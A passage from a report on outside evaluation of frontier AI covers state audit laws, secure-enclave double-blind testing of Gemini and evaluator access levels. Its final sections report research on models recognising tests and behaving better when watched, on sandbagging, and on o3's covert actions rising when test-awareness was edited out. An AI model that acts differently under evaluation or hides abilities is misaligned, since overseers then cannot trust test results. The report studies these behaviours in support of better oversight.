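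As Cooley describes the law, the auditor mainly examines the company, though news reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* have described the requirement as one for safety audits of AI models. Each year the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, identify any material departures from the law and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

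An Illinois auditor could therefore find, without running any prompts, that a company had ignored its own security procedures. The auditor could also check whether the company had used outside evaluators as it committed to do in its framework. But each company writes its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks contain vague promises. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken promises like these.

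The Illinois law also covers models that the public cannot use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, giving a third party access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer would not have to publish its pre-deployment report first.

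### California's rules for evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California bills on 9 September 2026. Both regulate evaluators, and neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in the state. A designated IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

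The original bill gave companies more reason to volunteer. In 2025 it offered civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it. This change avoids giving companies legal protection based on tests that remain unreliable.

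AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered" audit, meaning one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules:

- Auditors may not review their own work or have interests in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Payment for the audit is not by itself such an interest.
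- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the matter under audit.
- Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, along with any material gaps in their evidence or access.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from negotiating for a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends.

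AB 1405 will have limited reach at first, because benchmarking or privately testing a model is not normally an audit of compliance with state law, and SB 53 does not require such audits. AB 1405's value will depend mainly on later legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two bills lay the groundwork for later audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

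### The federal government and the White House accord

Congress has considered stronger duties. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on licensed IVOs but would override some state AI laws. If it passed without a strong audit requirement, developers could have fewer duties than they do now. Kalkar and colleagues still listed both measures as proposals in October 2026.

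The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

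The accord came 15 months before the first Illinois audits can fall due, so it could bring auditors into these companies sooner. But Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, while a company that abandons the accord risks only its reputation. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as endorsing self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires on outside evaluation | From when |
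|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that choose to sign | Independent testing of the most capable models, with exemptions | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure only | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure only | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, plus a yearly audit of compliance | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
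| California SB 813 | The state agency and evaluators that seek designation | Nothing from developers | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with California law | Nothing from developers; auditors must register and stay independent | January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | A pledge to use an external auditor, with no legal force | Signed September 2026 |

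None of these measures requires every large developer to let outsiders test its models. The EU code requires outside testing only for companies that sign it, and Illinois requires every large developer to undergo only an audit of compliance.

### Are there enough auditors?

Requiring companies to hire an auditor is of little use if hardly anyone is qualified to do the work. The specialised workforce is small, and Kalkar and colleagues add that it overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies under review. Evaluators and developers often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. People can also move quickly from one group to the other. When the Carnegie report was published, its list of contributors included an author who had moved to Anthropic and an adviser who had moved to OpenAI.

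The software trade group BSA opposed SB 813 partly for this reason. It called a state framework for IVOs premature and argued that the bill did too little to ensure that designated organisations were competent. A poorly qualified auditor with a state designation could do more harm than no auditor, because buyers would trust its findings.

Supporters of mandates can reply that few people will train for a profession that has no customers. The Illinois law gives auditors about 18 months to prepare and applies only to the largest developers, each of which needs one audit a year. Large firms are also entering the market. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 to build an evaluation practice. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet most of its requirements by following their existing professional standards. Accountants know how to check whether a company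 follows its written procedures, which is much of what Illinois requires, but they are less likely to know whether a test for deceptive behaviour works.

### Could audits become a formality?

Kalkar and colleagues warn that a profitable evaluation industry could reduce its work to standard checklists. The Illinois law leaves room for this, since an auditor could satisfy it by confirming that a company has published a framework, filed its reports and appointed the right committees, without learning whether its models are dangerous.

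Legal risk could make the problem worse. The law firm Cooley warns companies that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it too zealously might write down fewer doubts about its models, leaving less for an auditor who relies on documents to find.

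Publishing redacted audit reports offers some protection, because outside experts can compare them across companies and notice what an auditor failed to ask. California's requirement to list gaps in access would help too, though it does not apply to audits under Illinois law. The content of the frameworks probably matters more. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's main choices in implementing SB 53 include how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies to cover, and how to sort reports of AI incidents. If a framework had to name the tests a company will run and the results that would delay a release, an auditor could check whether the company had followed it.

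### Writing standards for a young science

Lawmakers also have to decide how much to specify in advance. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma because acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave the public exposed to serious harm. For example, a law written in 2023 might have required every developer to pass a fixed list of single-prompt tests, and companies would now be spending money on those instead of on tests of AI agents.

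The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for audits in general, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. The first few audits may therefore set the standard by default, regardless of their quality.

The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma, because evidence gathered under the law can inform stricter rules later. It calls the law a first step and says California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. This gradual approach suits a young science, but it works only if lawmakers revisit the subject.

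Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in requirements as methods improve. Regulators would begin with criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably, and an IVO would have to disclose when no sound method existed for answering a question. SB 813 follows part of this approach by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. It also requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This should keep the criteria technically current, but it gives developers a say in the rules for their own evaluators, much as MLCommons does with its members.

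### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. The law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes one qualified auditor's findings can hire another the next year. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

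The comparison is a fair warning, though the Illinois attorney general will receive every audit report and could notice if a company replaced its auditor after a critical report. Assigning auditors through a pooled fund would solve the problem more directly, but none of the measures in the table provides for that, so it would need new legislation. A smaller reform would let companies keep choosing their auditors while a public body rechecked a sample of finished audits, as the PCAOB does. AB 1405 lets California investigate an auditor after a complaint but does not require routine inspections.

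## Who may see the test questions and the model weights

A test can run only when the test questions and the model are on the same machine. In an ordinary black-box test, the developer receives the questions on its servers and could keep them for training. If the developer instead sends the model's weights to the evaluator, someone could steal them from the evaluator's computers. The thief could then run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals.

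Developers rarely risk giving outside evaluators their model weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. The few evaluators who get weights for other reasons, such as examining a model's internal computations, tend to have close ties to the developer.

In practice, evaluators usually reveal their questions to the company whose model they are testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need their privacy protected and that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

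### How leaked questions can raise a grade

Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 2% of AILuminate's prompts, the same rate as the reference system. On 12,000 hidden prompts it breaks the rules 240 times and earns Good. Now suppose that 60% of the prompts (7,200) have leaked to the developer and the system has learned to answer all of those safely. It still fails on 2% of the other 4,800, which makes 96 violations:

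40% × 2% = 0.8%

The system moves up a grade to Very Good, because the limit for that grade is 1%, half the reference rate. A user who asks it something new is still as likely to get a harmful answer as before. A leak of half the prompts would be enough to reach Very Good, but reaching Excellent, which has a limit of 0.1%, would take a leak of 95%.

A developer could train its model on benchmark prompts without meaning to. It may improve its safeguards by collecting dangerous requests from its logs and training the model to refuse them. Benchmark prompts in those logs look like any other dangerous requests, so the staff might not recognize them.

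There is good evidence that test questions leak, but for safety benchmarks most of it is indirect. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as showing strong signs of leakage in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* points out that the study concerned mathematical reasoning and that its abstract gives no such fraction. A leaked maths problem may come with its solution, whereas a leaked request for a bomb recipe raises a model's safety score only if someone trains the model to refuse it. Trask and colleagues also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.

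MLCommons plans to compare scores on old and new prompts, which would reveal such a leak. On 1,000 new prompts, the system in the example would give about 20 harmful answers, rather than the eight expected from its official score. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But in a black-box test, the new prompts go to the same servers as the old ones, so the evaluator has to expose new prompts to check whether the old ones are still usable.

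### What the older protections leave to trust

Contracts, no-logging promises and hidden question sets each fail in a different way.

A confidentiality agreement lets the evaluator sue the developer for misusing the test prompts, but only if the evaluator discovers the misuse. That is difficult because a model that has trained on the prompts looks much like one that has become safer. The agreement therefore deters deliberate copying by a company that fears getting caught, but does little about accidental training on the prompts that nobody notices.

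A promise not to log prompts is better than a promise not to train on them, because no one can train on a copy that doesn't exist. But keeping that promise depends on every system that handles a request. A large service may record requests in several places for debugging or to detect abuse, and one forgotten setting could break the promise. If the company keeps logs and only promises not to train on them, every team that later assembles training data has to know which records to leave out. Trask and colleagues think that prompts could accidentally end up in training even where a company has a contract and a no-logging system.

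Benchmark organisations can also withhold some questions. MLCommons keeps a hidden set for AILuminate and a reserve that no model has ever processed. Scale withheld its DualChem questions, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own.

Withholding test questions from publication keeps them out of public training data, but a company still receives them when evaluators test a model through its service. Holding some questions in reserve protects only those that nobody has used yet. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running the models themselves. For closed models, they need a way to run the test without the company seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the weights.

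### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while computing on it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues write that a dishonest computing provider could read its customers' data, or could run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results.

The chip creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Cloud staff who opened the machine and examined its memory would find only scrambled data.

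The enclave uses attestation to prove which program is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the enclave computes the layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip. The report must also contain a random number supplied by each user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

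A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the designers publish their source code and make the builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. A single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can then expose a substitution.

Attestation proves which software an enclave is running, but that software could still copy secrets to the internet, so designers disable remote logins and restrict what applications can send out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that protection has to cover the whole process, including prompts before they enter the enclave and answers until they reach an authorised recipient.

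Protecting two parties from each other also requires both to agree on the enclave's program and verify it before sending in data. Trask and colleagues explain this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each millionaire uses attestation to check that the enclave is running that program, and then sends in their own balance.

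The code used in an AI evaluation may itself contain secrets. The developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues address this by breaking the code down into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side may hide parts of its code if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of those operations can send data over a network, so an evaluator can approve code it cannot fully read.

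### The 2024 trial with public data

OpenMined first tried this kind of evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately small. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

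A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock assets, which had the same format as the real ones but made-up contents. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the work. Participants wanted something simpler to check, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site, instead of pages of technical detail.

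The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. It was a weaker test of secrecy, because neither side had secrets to protect and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

### The 2026 pilot with a proprietary model

The double-blind pilot of July and August 2026 used real secret material, including the weights of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and prompts from AILuminate's reserve. AVERI ran this evaluation in Google's cloud with OpenMined's PySyft software. The separate evaluation by Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

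AVERI already knew the AILuminate benchmark because its representatives had helped write the hazard definitions and rules. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and MLCommons had not shared them widely, even within its working groups.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
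2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. For a standard language-model interface they can skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its code and its confidential material through an encrypted connection.
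6. Each reviews the other's code, including a confirmation that any blacked-out parts use only approved operations, and gives its consent.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and Gemini's answers, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

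The public learned how the method worked but not how safe Gemini was, because the partners published no safety score. The technical paper also does not give the number of prompts or the cost. A published score would still not have been an official AILuminate grade, which requires the complete hidden set and MLCommons' private graders.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private weights |
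| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, number unpublished |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Code open to review | All of it | Not all of it |
| Published findings | The procedure and the time it took | The procedure and its faults |

### The faults in the pilot

The participants wrote the technical paper themselves, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. They still admit several faults, the most serious of which concerns the code. Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary functions remained. AVERI could not inspect all of them, and the approved list did not cover them all. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

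This gap affects the method's central promise, because the code that runs a model has to work on the decrypted prompts. Other barriers remained. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it could answer AVERI's questions without a network connection. But AVERI had to rely on trust more than the full design would require.

The enclave's operating system had a similar weakness. Google publishes its source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because Google's private signing keys go into each one. AVERI could check that the enclave was running an official release, but could not rebuild that release to confirm that it matched the public code.

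Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means an evaluator has to trust Google more.

These faults matter more in combination. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. That reassures a hospital that rents machines from a company with no interest in its patients. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider was part of Google, the company AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from, and Google also vouched for the enclave. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts is therefore too strong. Still, Google would have had to defeat or misuse several safeguards to see them, which protects the prompts far better than a promise not to keep logs.

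A neutral cloud would remove part of the problem. The 2024 trial ran on Azure, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that in principle anyone could operate the service that verifies attestation. With this arrangement, Google would have to place its weights on a competitor's machines and rely on the same kind of hardware protection it asked AVERI to accept. Google might reasonably hesitate, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights, whereas MLCommons can write new prompts after a leak.

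### Flaws in the hardware

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention that researchers have broken secure hardware by extracting data from a processor's internal workings, deliberately causing faults, or inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. They argue that finding these flaws helped CPU enclaves mature. GPU enclaves had less of a track record and were still in public beta during the 2024 trial.

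*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves. It cites newer attacks, including memory aliasing, which gets around the barrier between two addresses by making them point to the same piece of memory. The prototype's fingerprints cover the firmware and base software, so users can reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

Trask and colleagues offer a similar reply for the parts that only the chip company can inspect. A user can refuse firmware older than a chosen version. The manufacturer also supplies the same firmware to every customer, so a cloud provider cannot install a special version to spy on one evaluator. Both defences work well against known flaws but do nothing about a flaw that only an attacker knows. If the chip's secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, the chain of trust would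 fail.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that larger systems could leak information in new ways, since the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about a proprietary model. They call for research on this before evaluators use big clusters.

### Larger and unreleased models

Google took little risk with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research, Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. AVERI could have tested it as an ordinary customer, so the enclave mainly protected the prompts. A developer would lose much more if an unreleased flagship model were stolen.

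The pilot also fit on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which takes at least 13 such chips. NVIDIA's newer B200 has about 183 usable gigabytes, so six could hold the weights. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and that the next milestone is a cluster of many machines with encrypted connections.

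Developers' choice of chips is another obstacle. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reported after an October 2025 workshop that Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing. A developer that runs its best model on unsupported chips would have to adapt it to different hardware before an evaluation, and the evaluator would have to check whether the adapted version behaves the same way as the original.

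Governments have the strongest reason to solve these problems, because an agency may be unable to send secret questions about weapons or hacking to a company's servers. Isaac and colleagues name cybersecurity tests and government evaluations as important uses. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced a research agreement on testing AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. An agency with classified questions would probably not accept the pilot's arrangement, in which the developer's own company verified the enclave.

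Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain dangerous models during tests, because if a model changed its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring during the test to catch later changes.

### How much speed confidential computing costs

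Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but they take that figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides more detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in finding a small loss. But their method was careful, as they ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and then off.

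| Task on NVIDIA B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a model with unadapted software or unsuitable settings | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

Good and bad configurations differ widely in speed, mostly because of communication between the processor and the GPU. The chips calculate at nearly full speed, but each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. Asad and Grunseid built a simple imitation of a language model that sent about 181 commands at each step. With protection on, it ran 2.41 times slower. When they recorded all the commands and sent them as one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

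Even the worst of these figures is tolerable for a benchmark. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about 20 minutes longer at a 3% loss of speed and nearly seven hours longer at 40%. Tests that examine a model's internals may have a higher overhead, since Tinfoil (2026), another vendor, reports 33–38% for such work inside an enclave.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start and verify an enclave, or the overhead of connecting several machines. They also assumed that the hardware would keep data secret and did not test this.

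Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with making the pilot possible. A large company can spare these staff for a demonstration, but a small evaluator could struggle to review new code for every model. Standard contracts and reusable software that has already been inspected would probably save more than faster encryption would.

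### What secrecy cannot fix

Test questions can be poor even if they are kept hidden. MLCommons cautions that a good AILuminate result means only that the test found no critical weakness, and that scores vary with the choice of prompts. Scores also vary more by chance when a test has fewer prompts. For example, if an evaluator used 200 prompts on a system with a true violation rate of 2%, it would expect four harmful answers but could easily see anywhere from one to eight. The measured rate could then be between 0.5% and 4%, which spans Very Good to Fair on the earlier scale.

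Researchers also question how far test results apply to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. An enclave does not solve this problem, since a model may recognise a prompt it has never seen as a test from its style.

Developers can also raise scores without learning the questions. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. A company could do the same with double-blind tests unless the evaluator limited the number of attempts or published the result of every attempt.

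The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one people use. The technical paper does not describe comparing the uploaded weights with those of the public version of Gemini. An evaluator could roughly check this by sending the same non-secret prompts to both and comparing the answers. A stronger check would use attestation for the public product as well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets outsiders verify which versions of a model, its software and its standing instructions the company has approved. If a developer offered its chatbot through such a service, an evaluator could match the tested version to the public one.

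Double-blind testing also has a drawback for safety, because the developer cannot see the answers its model got wrong. Google had only AVERI's report to help it fix any weaknesses. After each test, an evaluator could release a small sample of failed prompts, retire them and replace them from a reserve. This would give the developer examples to work on while keeping the rest of the benchmark secret.

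## How much access evaluators need, and what deeper access risks

A double-blind test protects both sides' secrets, but the evaluator still gets only a set of answers. In AVERI's case, those answers could not show whether Gemini had recognised that it was being tested, or what it would do after a little retraining. To find out, an evaluator needs to do more with the model, read more about it and spend more time on it. Developers worry that this deeper access could also help a thief or a rival.

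### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people often group together as "access": what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then sort the options into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Answers, raw reasoning, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' verdicts | Full view of internal computations, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters |
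| **Documents** | Standing instructions, hazardous topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
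| **Finding it can support** | Testers found no obvious danger | Testers found no danger after targeted attempts to draw it out | Testers also checked the company's evidence and looked for hidden abilities inside the model |

Even Level 1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer has. If the helpful-only version gives alarming answers and the filtered version does not, the product's safety depends on its safeguards, and the evaluator knows to attack those next.

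Level 2 access helps evaluators find abilities that a model does not readily show. If a model gives poor answers about a dangerous pathogen, but a small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated biology makes those answers accurate, the model probably already had the knowledge. The filters' verdicts also show whether a filter or the model itself blocked a request.

Level 3 lets evaluators examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter that answer). Charnock and colleagues expect this to give the most accurate results. But their evidence comes from open-weight models, because in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed one.

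They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for models with much greater capabilities, and Level 3 where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it is partly circular, because only the developer can judge how capable a model is before the level of outside access is chosen.

The description of Level 1 is also inconsistent. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at this level have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet Level 1 allows 20 working days, which they elsewhere describe as enough for both. They took the 20 working days from the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

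One kind of access can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. When time is short, word probabilities help by letting evaluators reach a firm result from fewer answers. But extra documents do not help an evaluator who has no time to read them. No amount of documentation replaces access to the model's internals when evaluators are looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, because they are unlikely to find the trigger by chance.

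The three levels do not list staff support separately, though evaluators need someone to fix broken interfaces and explain unfamiliar settings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a liaison, as firms in other industries do for their auditors.

### Access to a model and confidence in a company

An evaluator could have Level 3 access to a model and still know little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which rate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

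At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation, which could include checking how it divides its computing power between projects.

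At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For example, they would have to know that the company had not given them a specially prepared model or left out an internal project. Brundage and colleagues say that neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. For now, even a thorough outside evaluation depends on the developer being broadly honest about what it hands over.

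### What a larger sample can show

Some failures are so rare that an evaluator needs a large number of trials to see one. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 trials. An evaluator who runs 500 trials has a 61% chance of missing the failure (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 3,000 trials, the chance falls to about 5%. A product that handles ten million similar requests would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers, so 500 trials without a failure are weak evidence that users won't encounter one.

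Rarer failures need proportionally larger samples. If a model fails once in 10,000 trials on average, the same 3,000 trials would miss the failure 74% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 to cut that risk back to 5%. Running 30,000 trials for each of 100 scenarios takes three million prompts. Limits on the number of requests, or a few extra days of testing, can therefore change what an evaluator can conclude.

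The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending one prompt 3,000 times shows how reliably a model handles that prompt, but it won't expose a failure that only a different wording triggers.

Some tests need fewer requests if evaluators can see word probabilities. If a model has to answer yes or no, an evaluator can read the probability of each answer directly, so a single request would reveal even a 0.1% chance of the wrong answer. The method is less useful for long answers, because the harmful part may depend on hundreds of earlier word choices.

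### When the model recognises the test

Running more trials reduces error from chance, but not error from a model behaving differently during tests, because every trial measures the same altered behaviour. If a model always recognises the test and behaves well in it, an evaluator will see no failures, however many trials they run.

Partial recognition makes the problem harder to spot. If the model that fails once in 1,000 uses recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, its failure rate in the test drops to one in 10,000. The evaluator's 3,000 trials, which seemed enough, would then miss the problem 74% of the time, and the evaluator would have no reason to suspect it.

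A model that hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, causes a similar problem. If the model deliberately gives wrong answers to questions about hacking, a longer test will still underestimate its ability, even though the score will look more precise.

Developers' system cards report that several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Evaluators can catch this when the model writes it in its reasoning and the company lets them read that reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer deal with this problem through black-box tests.

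Finding such a remark does not prove that it changed the model's behaviour. To check, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions. When they removed the passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results are good evidence that recognising a test made o3 behave better. An evaluator who saw only the unedited 13.2% would have underestimated the model's tendency to act covertly by almost half. Ordinary black-box access does not allow such editing.

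Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put into words. Using a newer method that translates activations into text, it found such signs 16% of the time. Evaluators who only read a model's reasoning, which Level 1 allows, could therefore miss most cases.

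Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. This technique, called steering, is more informative than only reading the activations because it shows what the model does when it is less likely to think it is being tested.

Based on this work, Apollo Research recommends that evaluators get, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. If a company steers its model during its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to steer it too. More generally, Apollo recommends giving them access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

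The last recommendation has the strongest case. A company that relies on steering to argue that its model is safe has already accepted that ordinary tests are not enough, and outsiders cannot check its argument without the same tool. Providing the tool also takes little extra work, because the company has already built it.

Apollo's advice to assume that models always recognise when they are being tested, and that this always affects the results, goes beyond its evidence. The recognition rates it cites for Mythos Preview are well below 100%, and its estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour comes mainly from one older model. The advice is a reasonable precaution for tests of deception, because a model that recognised only the most serious scenarios as tests could do well on average and still be dangerous. It matters less for a test of whether a chatbot gives careless medical advice.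 Apollo also specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

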